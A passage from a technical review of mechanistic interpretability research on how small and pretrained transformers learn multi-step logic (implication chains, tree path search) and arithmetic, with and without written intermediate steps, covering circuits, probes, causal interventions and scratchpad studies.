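An attention head computes a query by multiplying the residual stream by a learned matrix $W_Q$. The query is in different coordinates from the residual stream, so the output weights cannot translate it directly into letters. Multiplying by the inverse of $W_Q$ would not help, because with one head $W_Q$ is a 128 × 128 matrix, and its exact inverse would recover the whole residual stream, including information the head does not use.

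Maltoni and Ferrara therefore use a truncated pseudoinverse. A standard decomposition writes any such matrix as

$$W = U\Sigma V^{T}$$

This amounts to 128 separate channels. Each reads one direction of the input, multiplies it by a number $\sigma_i$, its singular value, and writes the result along one direction of the output. The truncated pseudoinverse keeps the $k$ strongest channels and runs them backwards, dividing by $\sigma_i$ instead of multiplying:

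$$W_k^{+} = V_k \Sigma_k^{+} U_k^{T}$$

The researchers choose $k$ so that the retained channels make up a given share of the total:

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{128}\sigma_i}$$

Multiplying the query by $W_k^{+}$ gives a vector in residual-stream coordinates, and applying the output weights to that vector ranks the letters in it. Keys and values work the same way, with their own matrices.

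Maltoni and Ferrara checked the circuits against these measurements on 4,096 new examples. The letter that layer 1 was expected to copy ranked first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.072 for rule completion and 1.011 for rule chaining. The position that should supply the answer received 99.2% of the attention in rule completion and 99.8% in rule chaining. The decoded queries, keys and values also contained the expected letters, with average ranks between 1.000 and 1.040.

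The decoding is less informative about keys than about queries and values. The researchers kept about 50 of the 128 channels for queries and values, but keys became readable only with about 110. A decoded key is therefore close to a copy of whatever the residual stream contains at that position. The researchers also had no automatic method for choosing the thresholds.

The attention shares are stronger evidence here than they would be in an ordinary transformer, because layer 2 has a single head and no feed-forward layer. If 99.2% of its attention goes to one position, nearly everything it adds comes from there. Layer 1 leaves mostly a copy of A at the ">", so B has hardly any other route to the output.

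These statistics don't cover the final decision. For that stage, Maltoni and Ferrara show links averaged over positive training examples, using a lower display threshold than for the other stages (0.1 instead of 0.4). The copied F ranked only third at the dash. The explanation is therefore weakest on how the model reaches its decision.

The same stage also developed last. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy on whole answers jumped to about 20% at pass 30 and to about 60% at pass 50, and reached its final level around pass 65. At pass 30 the induction heads existed but worked well only on the first implications of a chain, which appear in most training examples. At pass 50 the model wrote every chain correctly, but its verdict was right only 54.7% of the time, little better than guessing.

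### Verdicts without written steps

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained models to answer the same question with a single 1 or 0. They gave these models six layers, eight heads and feed-forward layers, and raised the number of examples from about 4,000 to 150,000. The models got nearly all the training examples right but did little better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the data. Six layers should in principle be enough to follow five implications, one per layer, but training on the 1 or 0 alone didn't teach the models to do this.

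The result had been very different with an earlier version of the data, in which every positive example was a complete chain of five implications and only the negative examples contained an extra letter. A model with two layers, two heads and feed-forward layers learned that task without written steps from 36,864 examples. The researchers found no induction heads in it, and further tests showed that it had learned to count the distinct letters in the prompt, six for a positive example and seven for a negative one.

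The researchers had also trained a model with written steps on data with this flaw, and it behaved much like the model described above. Counting letters could have given it the verdict, but not any of the implications it had to write first. This is probably the clearest evidence in the study that the form of the output affects what a model learns, because the task and the flaw in the data stayed the same.

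Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general explanation for both failures in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the count of each token in the whole input, gives useful information about the answer. In the flawed data, the token counts alone determine the answer, so the degree is zero.

Their main example is a graph that forms either one loop of $2n$ nodes or two loops of $n$ nodes. The model must determine whether two marked nodes are connected. Any $n-1$ links look the same in both cases, so the model has no information about the answer until it combines at least $n$ links. Training adjusts weights in small steps and relies on partial success, which this task doesn't allow. A transformer with ten million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached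 seven.

When Abbe and colleagues had a model write out the path from one marked node, it learned the task easily, because each new node depends on only about three tokens. They prove the negative result for a variant of the loop task under certain assumptions, and conjecture that it holds in general. The theory concerns what happens as $n$ grows, so it doesn't strictly apply to chains of five. It does fit Maltoni and Ferrara's finding that models learned step by step or through token counts but not from the verdict alone.

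### Climbing a tree

In the implication task, each letter begins at most one implication, but a node in a tree can lead to more than one other, so the model has to choose between them. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses binary trees of 16 numbered nodes, in which each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 links in shuffled order, followed by the goal, which is a leaf (a node with no children), and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal.

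Suppose the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. If node 4 has two children, the links that start at 4 do not show which child leads to 9. Searching upward from 9 is easy because every node except the root has exactly one parent, so one can look up the parent of 9, then the parent of 5, and so on. But the model has to write the path downward, so it needs to do most of the upward search before it can write the first step.

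Maltoni and Ferrara call this vertical reasoning because the steps take place in successive layers before the next token appears. They call the implication model's procedure horizontal reasoning because its steps take place across successive written tokens.

Brinkmann and colleagues used a network with six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. In layer 1, attention copies the parent in each link to the position of the child, and copies the goal to the last position of the text. In layer 2, the head at the last position matches the link that ends in 9, the goal, and retrieves 5. Layers 3, 4 and 5 repeat this step and retrieve 2, 8 and then 4, the root. The last position now holds the whole path, and the model outputs 8, the next node after the root. The researchers call these deduction heads. They work like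 induction heads in reverse, matching the second item of a pair and retrieving the first.

To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a form of causal intervention. According to their hypothesis, layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell-1$ links above the goal. They took two trees that share this node but may differ in every other respect, and replaced the output of the head on one tree with its output on the other. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do as well as before. They measured

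$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss of the edited model, of uniform guessing and of the original model. The score was close to 100% for paths of up to five links, the most that layers 2 to 6 can climb one at a time.

For goals further away, the model uses other positions as working memory. It starts additional upward searches from other nodes at commas and at tokens whose content it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. The searches run in parallel, before the goal appears in the text. If a register token holds a path from A to B and the last position holds a path from B to the goal, the model can join them.

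A probe recovered these partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 score of 92.8%, which combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links that the probe finds. When the researchers replaced the register vectors with vectors from another tree, the model's performance didn't change on paths of up to four links and hardly changed on paths of five, but it clearly dropped on longer paths.

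The last two layers also contain a fallback. Their heads attend to every link except those that start at the current node. Each of these links lowers the score of its child node and raises the score of its parent. The two effects roughly cancel for most nodes inside the tree, because they are both a child and a parent, while the scores of leaves only fall. The current node's children don't have their scores lowered, so those with children of their own get a net increase. The model therefore tends to continue towards a node that isn't a dead end. This is a heuristic in the same sense as those of the arithmetic neurons.

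The fallback works better than one might expect because long paths in small trees leave the model few choices. A path of 15 links uses all 16 nodes, so the tree has no branches. A path of 12 links leaves only three nodes for side branches. Brinkmann and colleagues accounted for this in the register experiment by testing only positions where the model had to choose between children.

*Deductive Logic in Language Models* does not explain how the model joins its partial paths. It suggests a comparison with a graph theory method in which each step doubles the length of the known connections, so four steps would cover paths of up to 16 links. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports a mechanism of this kind in other six-layer transformers. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer can merge two such sets, so the reach can double with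 each layer.

Ma and Sojoudi construct transformers that double their reach in a similar way. With $k$ layers, these transformers look ahead $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, or nine steps with six layers. The tree model may well join paths this way too, but the evidence for merging comes from networks that use different embeddings and let every position attend to both earlier and later positions.

### Written steps as a curriculum

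Brinkmann and colleagues describe their task as having no chain of thought, because the model has to search several steps ahead before it writes anything. Maltoni and Ferrara count it as chain-of-thought training, because the training output contains the whole path. The path does consist of intermediate steps, but the model writes them in an order that doesn't help it make the first choice.

Maltoni and Ferrara trained their two-layer network on paths in both directions. Their results for the two tasks were as follows:

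| Task | What the model writes | Network | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | Chain and verdict | 2 layers | About 100% |
| Implications | Verdict only | 6 layers | Near chance |
| Tree, root to leaf | Path | 6 layers | 99.9% |
| Tree, root to leaf | Path | 2 layers | 54% |
| Tree, leaf to root | Path | 2 layers | 99.7% |
| Tree, biased node numbers | Verdict only | 6 layers | 80–90% |
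| Tree, bias removed | Verdict only | 6 layers | 50–60% |

The two-layer network learned the upward path in two passes through the data and formed circuits like those for rule completion. It was still at 54% on the downward path after 50 passes. Written steps evidently help a shallow network only if it can look up each step.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes the same difficulty in star-shaped graphs, where many branches leave the starting node. During training, the model sees the correct path up to the current node. It can predict most nodes by finding the one link that leaves the previous node, but this fails at the start, where it must choose between branches. The 54% would make sense if the two-layer network followed single links and guessed at some of the forks, though Maltoni and Ferrara did not analyse the network's errors.

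A model can avoid the problem by writing a longer output. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write the upward path first and then reverse it, so they carry out in text the search that the deep network performs in its layers.

The six-layer network learned the downward path even though the first step requires a search that the training output doesn't show, much as in the verdict-only task. Maltoni and Ferrara think this was possible because the written path acts as a curriculum, providing easy cases to learn first. The last nodes of a path are close to the goal, so predicting them takes only a short search. After one pass through the data, the model predicted these nodes far more accurately than the early ones, and the difference shrank with further training.

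The model likewise learned short paths before long ones. After two passes, it did worst on paths of intermediate length, probably because trees with these paths have more forks than trees with very long paths.

The order of learning fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not test whether the hard cases became unlearnable without the easy ones. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* provides a partial check, because its models learned to output only the next node, without the rest of the path. They reached near-perfect accuracy when the training data contained an even mix of short and long searches, but did poorly on long searches when those were rare in training. A range of difficulty therefore seems to matter more than a written path. But these models trained on 883 million examples, compared with 150,000 trees for the model that wrote the path, so writing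 the path may still greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

For the verdict-only version of the tree task, Maltoni and Ferrara removed one link from each tree, either on the path to the goal or on another branch, and asked whether the root still led to the goal. A model trained on this task at first reached 80–90% accuracy. This surprised them because the task is at least as hard as the implication task that models had failed to learn without steps.

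They traced the success to the program Brinkmann and colleagues had used to generate the trees. It built the main path from randomly chosen nodes and attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so away from the main path, a child always had a higher number than its parent. A link from 8 to 2, for instance, had to start on the main path. The model could use such clues without following any links, although the paper doesn't specify which ones it used. After the researchers removed this bias, accuracy fell to 50–60%.

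The flaw doesn't undermine the upward search. Maltoni and Ferrara removed the flaw before repeating the original experiment, and their model still reached 99.9%. They report that their results confirm the earlier findings. They also stopped using separate tokens for a node as parent and as child, so the network had to infer each node's role from its place in the pair.

### How far the circuits amount to rules

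Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that their models learned the underlying inference rules. There is good evidence that what the models learned doesn't depend on the specific letters. Twenty letters allow only 380 different implications, and the 3,072 training prompts contain 15,360, so the model saw each one about 40 times. Memorizing them would have been useless, because A>B is true in one prompt and absent from the next. The model has to read the implications from the prompt and apply the same lookup whatever the letters are.

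The same numbers limit what the test can show. Training and test examples came from the same program, so the test recombined implications and roles that had appeared in training. A stricter test would exclude some pairs of letters from training, or exclude one letter from one role. Brinkmann and colleagues also tested on trees from their training distribution, so their results have the same limit.

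Their interventions do help with another weakness, which is that Maltoni and Ferrara only observed their model and never changed a vector to see what would happen. In the worked example, one could replace the copy of A at the first ">" with a copy of D, and the model should then write E instead of B. Causal scrubbing tests the tree model similarly by checking whether a head's output depends only on the node it supposedly found. The results support the claim that the model searches upward for paths of up to five links, and the register experiment shows that longer paths depend on the partial searches.

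Neither experiment used the implication model, but that model and the tree model both match one item of a pair and retrieve the other. The tree results therefore make Maltoni and Ferrara's reading of the attention links more credible. The results don't support their account of the final decision, because the tree model has no counterpart to that step.

The implication circuits also rely on a fixed layout. Layer 1 copies letters by one or two places, and layer 2 recognises the start of an implication at least partly by its position. An extra space or a sixth implication might therefore break the procedure, although a person could still apply the rule easily. The tree study does not remove this doubt, because its analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves up to the root, although training used shuffled lists. The register tokens also have preferred starting points. One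 position usually began its search from node 6, and switched to another node when 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the prompt. This preference is closer to a memorised habit than to a general rule, even though the search that follows is the same from any node.

The implication model always writes exactly five places, so it cannot be tested on chains that need a sixth step. Results from related tasks are discouraging. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to write six-step searches, which it did with perfect accuracy, but it failed on twelve-step searches even though the graphs had the same number of nodes and links. The model generalised to twelve steps when the researchers made each new step depend only on the question and the current node. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps succeeded at 13 and 14 steps but not beyond. A model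 can therefore be perfectly accurate on new examples of a familiar length while using a procedure that depends on that length.

Maltoni and Ferrara's inference from a task to the strategy a model uses for it is also less certain than their account of the circuits. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a model that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors for the links of a graph, and contrasts this method with the tree model's layer-by-layer search. Networks can therefore also find a path between unordered symbols using a continuous measure of distance.

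## Arithmetic trained with written steps

Maltoni and Ferrara's logic model learned to look up rules while writing out a chain of implications, whereas their arithmetic models learned from answers alone. Training models to write out arithmetic steps helps separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the task. If models trained this way compute by digit rules, the steps explain much of the difference between the logic and arithmetic results.

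### What the steps change in 47 × 36

The schoolbook method splits 47 × 36 into 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1410, which add up to 1692. The table compares what a model needs for each digit of the answer, from lowest to highest.

| Digit of 1692 | Directly from 47 and 36 | From 282 and 1410 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42, so 2, carry 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, so 9, carry 4 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
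| Hundreds | 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, so 6, carry 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Thousands | the carried 1 | 1 |

Without steps, the tens and hundreds digits depend on all four input digits, whereas with steps, each digit of the answer depends on only two written digits and sometimes a carry. The steps are also simpler than the whole problem. The 8 in 282, for example, comes from 4 × 6 and the carry from 7 × 6, so it doesn't depend on the 3 in 36. The difference grows quickly with the length of the numbers. When a model multiplies two four-digit numbers directly, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digit pairs.

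Researchers often call such written steps a scratchpad. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that they help. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that detailed intermediate steps raise accuracy and reduce the number of examples a model needs. Qiu and colleagues also found that each attention head in their one-layer model concentrated on three neighbouring digits during addition. That is too few when a carry runs through several columns, which is one reason direct answers are difficult for a small network.

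Written steps could make a model more accurate even if it does not use digit rules. Encoding-Regression-Decoding can account for these steps, because its fitted function takes the output so far as an input. On this reading, 282 and 1410 are two more inputs to a regressor, which now has to fit a sum (a flat function) instead of a product (a curved one). If so, a model trained with steps should still do worse on numbers far from its training examples.

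### A square of missing sums

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model needs similar examples in its training data, which they call case-based reasoning, or does equally well without them, which they call rule-based reasoning. They took all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, removed the 441 in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, and trained GPT-2, a pretrained model with 124 million weights, on the rest.

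When GPT-2 trained on a random 70% of the sums and gave answers directly, it got all the others right. With the square removed from the training data, it did well near the edges of the square but failed in the middle. Removing a smaller square, with a side of 10 instead of 20, caused no errors. Similar failures appeared with the square in other positions, with digit frequencies balanced, with larger numbers, and in other tasks such as addition in base 9.

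The removed square has the same flaw as the square in the binary experiment, since it removes every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5. But missing digit combinations explain this pattern poorly. The sums 41 + 42 and 49 + 49 both require 4 + 4 in the tens column, so a model without that combination should fail on both, regardless of their distance from the edge. The results for direct answers therefore fit an approximation in a value space quite well.

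On modular addition, GPT-2 was also less accurate on the examples left out of training, which is harder to explain. A network that adds angles should handle a gap in its training data easily, because consecutive numbers are scattered around its circles. GPT-2 may not add angles, but Hu and colleagues also removed examples in the setting Zhong and colleagues had used to study the Clock and the Pizza. Accuracy on the missing examples rose late in training but stayed well below accuracy on the training data. So even a network that can learn a precise trigonometric method may need examples from all parts of the input space to find that method or make it reliable.

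Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to write out the addition column by column before giving the answer. For squares with a side of 20 or more, the steps raised accuracy considerably. They also changed the hole into two triangles with almost no correct answers, and the edges of these triangles followed the lines where a column starts to carry.

The model failed on 47 + 48, for example, which needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that never occurs in the training data. It succeeded on 42 + 43, which needs only 4 + 4. It also failed on 57 + 58, which needs 5 + 5 + 1.

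This is strong evidence against treating the steps as extra inputs to a regressor. The training data included 57 + 61, and 61 is only three more than the 58 in 57 + 58. Models that answered directly had generalized across larger gaps in the square with a side of 10. The model also doesn't seem to use a small regression within each column. Its training data included 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, so any reasonable fitted function would put 4 + 4 + 1 close to 9. The failures look more like missing entries in a lookup table.

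Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't learn rule-based reasoning even with a scratchpad, because they repeat steps they have seen without generalising them. This conclusion depends on how much a learner may reasonably store as part of a rule. Their definition allows rule-based reasoning to rely on a finite set of memorised "unit rules", as long as the training data can easily cover them. Column addition needs only 200 such rules, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and the removed square deleted a few of them. A pupil who memorised the table without those entries would make the same mistakes.

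A better test of a symbolic rule is whether the model uses the same addition table in every column, and the evidence on this is mixed. The training data had no examples with 4 + 4 in the tens column, so the model must have transferred that step from the units column or remembered it from pretraining. But the larger triangle begins where the total reaches 100, so it appears to include sums such as 52 + 53, which need 5 + 5 in the tens column. The model had often seen 5 + 5 in the units column.

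For the smaller square, with a side of 10, the model with steps did worse than the one without, even though the training data still contain all the necessary steps (for instance, 41 + 49 uses 4 + 4 + 1). Missing steps can't explain this result, but the rarity of some steps might.

Pretraining can also change the result. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a larger model, from random weights only on base-9 addition without steps, it showed a hole. It got 30.2% of the sums in the held-out square right, compared with 92% in a random split. The pretrained version showed no clear hole, but its accuracy fell to 51.46% on six-digit numbers. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned something useful in pretraining, but not a rule that works at every length.

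### Reciting the rule

A scratchpad line such as "7 + 6 + 0 = 3" gives the result of a step without explaining it, so the model has to infer that the 0 is a carry and the 3 is the last digit of 13. Hu and colleagues thought this might limit what models learn from scratchpads. Their alternative, rule-following fine-tuning, puts a short program for column addition in the prompt. For each step, the model copies the relevant line of the program, such as "total = digit1 + digit2 + carry", and then writes the new values of the variables.

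The models were trained on numbers with up to five digits and tested on longer ones. With this method, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, while the scratchpad version got fewer than 40%. GPT-3.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95% on twelve-digit sums. This much smaller training set suggests that GPT-3.5 already had most of the ability to follow a program and only needed to learn when to use it.

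The models always chose the right line of the program, and their remaining errors came from executing it wrongly. For example, one instruction removes the last digit from a list, and a model occasionally removed two. These errors became more common as the numbers got longer. The models had apparently learned the order of the steps better than how to carry out each one. Estimating the total would produce different errors, since losing a digit can change the answer by any amount.

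As in the implication task, the prompt supplies the rules and the model retrieves the one it needs. Hu and colleagues did not look inside the models, so they can't say whether similar attention circuits do the retrieving. The method's benefit depends on how familiar the task is. Giving GPT-3.5 the program and a few worked examples, without further training, improved its base-9 addition, but on ordinary sums it did worse than when asked directly. A model that already has a good method for addition may gain nothing from following another one.

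### Procedure first, sums later

The difference between choosing a step and carrying it out also appears during training. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million weights from scratch on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian, covering the four basic operations on numbers of up to three digits. The solutions follow GASING, a teaching method that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry appears. To add 47 and 36, a pupil first writes 4 + 3 = 7, then computes 7 + 6 = 13, changes the 7 to 8 and appends the 3. This order suits a language model because the model can write the first step before computing the carry.

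The researchers saved the model at several stages of training and tested whether each written step depended on the right earlier ones. They blocked attention from one step to an earlier step that supplied a value it needed, and measured how much worse the model predicted the later step. They then did the same with an irrelevant earlier step.

Even before the model could solve many problems, blocking the relevant step did more damage than blocking other steps. At that stage, the model followed the method in the right order but often got small sums wrong, and the errors carried through to the answer. As these errors became rarer, accuracy rose from below 10% to about 60%, and it eventually exceeded 80% on new problems. Probes for the digit the model was about to write also became more accurate over this period, mainly in the last layers.

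Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare the later improvement to mental arithmetic, in which a practised person recalls that 7 + 6 is 13 without working it out. This comparison fits the missing table entries in Hu and colleagues' experiment. But the probes only show that the digit became easier to read from the model's vectors, which would also happen if the model computed it with waves or heuristics. The blocking experiment is better evidence for the procedure, because it shows that the later steps use the values in the earlier ones.

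Written steps therefore seem to make the way the model organises a calculation rule-like, but how it computes within each step remains an open question. A chain of implications involves no calculation within a step, because the model only has to find and copy a letter.

### Taking the steps away again

Models can also keep some of what they learned from written steps after they stop writing them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two small transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, learned from scratch on the same 80,800 problems, and wrote the lowest digit first. One trained on answers alone. The other trained with a procedure called implicit chain of thought. Its training data first included complete written steps (the partial products and a running total), and the researchers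 removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps on each pass through the data, until the model also had to go straight from the problem to the answer.

The model trained with vanishing steps got every test problem right. The directly trained model got about 1% right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit early and the third-lowest later, but never learned the four in between. A network with twelve layers did no better. Deng and colleagues had found that much larger pretrained models were also weak on the middle digits.

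The researchers describe the calculation with one intermediate number for each column. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here $c_k$ is the output digit and $r_k$ the carry. For the tens column of 47 × 36, $\hat c_1$ is 49, which gives the digit 9 and a carry of 4.

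To find which input digits affected each output digit, Bai and colleagues first changed one input digit at a time and recorded how the scores of the output digits changed. In the successful model, the middle digits of the product depended on all the input digits they should depend on, whereas in the directly trained model some of these dependencies were missing. A linear probe also read $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from the successful model than from the directly trained one.

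This model collects the digits in two stages. In the first layer, each head usually attends to one digit from each number and stores the result at the position being processed. In the second layer, the heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for the next output digit. To write $c_2$, for instance, the model needs the pairs $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. The first layer has stored $a_2b_0$ at the position of $b_0$ and the other two pairs at the position of $b_2$, so the second layer attends to those positions. The model collects the pairs for the carry in a similar way. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model also stored partial results at earlier positions, although its written output had never contained those results.

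These attention patterns look like a rule about positions, because the same positions supply the same digit pairs whatever the digits are. They also qualify Deng and colleagues' conclusion that models don't compute with partial products, since the models in that study had trained mainly on direct answers.

The calculation on the digits is more numerical. A first-layer head adds a vector for one digit to a vector for the other, weighting each by the attention it receives. Bai and colleagues say that the heads represent partial products this way, and they call the resulting set of points a Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of a point from one set and a point from another. Adding the vectors for 4 and 6 identifies the pair but doesn't produce 24, so a later part of the network, probably a feed-forward layer, must do the multiplication.

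The successful model also arranges the digits in a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one end and the odd digits the other, with each digit opposite the one that differs from it by 5. A small set of waves, like those in pretrained models, can describe this arrangement. Six wave terms explained a median of 84% of the variation in the embeddings and 99% in the final layer. Six terms would explain more than half of the variation in ten random values, so 84% is only moderate evidence of the pattern, but 99% is convincing. The directly trained model showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

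The researchers then tested their diagnosis by training a new model without written steps but with a second objective, to make $\hat c_k$ readable by a linear probe from two heads in the second layer. This model reached 99% accuracy. Its attention patterns resembled those of the first successful model, though one head attended to all the necessary digits at once.

The written steps were therefore one way to supply a useful intermediate target, and a number that never appears in the text worked almost as well. That number is at most 350 in these problems, and a linear regression can recover it. The model must select the right digit pairs by position before it can estimate this number, and it never estimates the whole product, although a supporter of Encoding-Regression-Decoding could fairly interpret the work in each column as a small regression. The evidence is less complete for the model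 trained with vanishing steps, because Bai and colleagues did not swap its internal running totals to test whether the output digits and carries changed as predicted.

Direct training can fail, but a network doesn't always need intermediate targets to learn multiplication. Maltoni and Ferrara's binary models learned it from answers alone, though they saw three quarters of all possible pairs, while Bai and colleagues' models saw roughly one in a thousand. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from notation, because the digits depend on one another over long distances only when numbers are written in a single line. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each operation involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. On this view, written steps help only partly, because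 they give the model more time but keep the single line.

### Carries and finite states

In column addition, the only information passed from one column to the next is whether there is a carry, however long the numbers are. The procedure can therefore be described as a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that determines the next state from the current one and the next input. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies this idea to the internal mechanisms of transformers that write out their steps. It examines state tracking, the ability to keep the current state up to date as new inputs arrive.

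Writing a rule as a finite table allows an unusually strong test of whether a model has learned it. If each step depends only on a table entry and the model gets every entry right, it must also be right on numbers of any length. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a system that meets this condition. A conventional program shows a language model with 0.8 billion weights three cells of a worksheet at a time, such as two digits and a carry. The model outputs the resulting digit, the new carry and the next operation, which the program writes down before moving to the next cells. Addition needs 242 different three-cell views, and all the procedures together need 2,446. The model got 12 of these right before training and all of them after.

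This guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary chain of thought, in which a model can read everything it has written so far. Mohsenvand proves this with an artificial model that looks up every step correctly but has an attention head that pushes it towards a wrong answer. The head's influence grows with the number of steps, so for any finite set of tests, one can set it to cause errors only in calculations longer than the longest test. Real models need not contain such a head, but a perfect score on written sums up to some length can't rule one out.

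The strongest current models get most long calculations right. Mohsenvand gave ten language models of very different strength 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All of these three models' errors were in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. None of the other seven models solved more than 199. Sketchpad solved all 220, but it is a poor model of how other systems work because its program keeps track of the place in the calculation, which a language model with a scratchpad has to do through attention.

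### Whether the written algorithm is the one computed

A model may write out column addition and still get its answer in another way. Steps written before the answer can influence it, so researchers can test whether they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its mistaken account of its own addition after answering, so that account could not have influenced the answer.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, with and without written reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct is an open model with about seven billion weights. The first version had learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the second had also learned from preferences between pairs of answers. The final version had then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for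 answers that a program could check.

On problems where the final version completed answers both with and without written reasoning, the reasoning raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, from 86.9% to 93.1%. The supervised version gained 5.0 points, which was not statistically significant, and the preference-trained version lost 2.6. When Dalton compared the supervised and final versions on the same problems, their gains did not differ significantly. So there is only weak evidence that the later training made the written steps improve accuracy more.

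To test whether the written reasoning itself affects the answers, Dalton gave each model reasoning that another version had written. On a set of 100 easier problems, the supervised version answered 89 correctly after reading its own reasoning and 96 after reading the final version's. The final version scored 91 and 95 on the same two sets of reasoning. The quality of the steps mattered more than which model read them. Both versions did best without any written steps, with 99 and 98 correct answers, so they evidently had another way to add on problems this easy.

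Mistakes in the written steps are further evidence of whether the models use them. On ten problems that both versions could solve without steps, the supervised version had written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. When given that reasoning again, the supervised version repeated the mistake on all ten problems. The final version repeated it on seven and recovered on the other three. Wrong reasoning can therefore make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. This doesn't prove that the models calculate from each step, since they could also copy a result from near the end of the text.

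Dalton also blocked the model's attention to parts of the reasoning while it continued to write. Hiding only the statement that uses a carry reduced accuracy little more than hiding a random statement. The carry usually also appears in the preceding statement, so Dalton next hid both. This reduced the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding a random pair of statements reduced it to 78.6%. The supervised version's accuracy fell to 57.1% with both statements hidden, compared with 89.3% with a random pair hidden.

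This is reasonable evidence that the models rely on written carries, but hiding a carry also changed digits in other columns and made the models fail to finish more often. If the models followed column addition exactly, hiding a carry should mainly affect the digit that needs it and any carry that follows from it.

The search for an internal carry was less successful. Probes predicted the incoming carry with 71% to 74% accuracy at the end of the prompt, where always guessing the more common value would give 57%. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, they did hardly better than guessing. Dalton then tried three ways of changing the carry inside the model, using problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. Pushing the vectors along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in other directions. Swapping a learned part of the vectors between two problems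 produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the supervised version and 12.5% for the final one. Swapping whole vectors just before the model computed the column did not produce the predicted answer in any of 64 test pairs.

The models may still use carries despite these failures. The information may be spread over more layers and positions than Dalton changed. A model that has just written "carry 1" also hardly needs a separate copy in its vectors, because it can read the carry from the text, so an edit that leaves the text unchanged might have no effect. A more direct test would change only the written carry, from 1 to 0. A model that follows the written algorithm should then give a next digit that is too low by one, or write a 9 where it would have written a 0.

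## Logic in pretrained models, and one model tested on both domains

A network trained only on implications or trees solves one kind of problem, and its prompts always have the same layout. A pretrained model processes a logic problem as ordinary text, using the same weights as for recipes and computer code. Researchers looking for rules in such a model first have to find the few components that matter for the problem.

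### Finding the rule that the question asks about

*A Implies B* (2024) describes such a search in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical problem gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. The model has to find the truth value of C, so the rule about D and E is a distraction. After a few solved examples in the prompt, the models write a short proof, which in this case starts with "A is true". On problems with "or", Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on a mixture of "or" and "and" problems.

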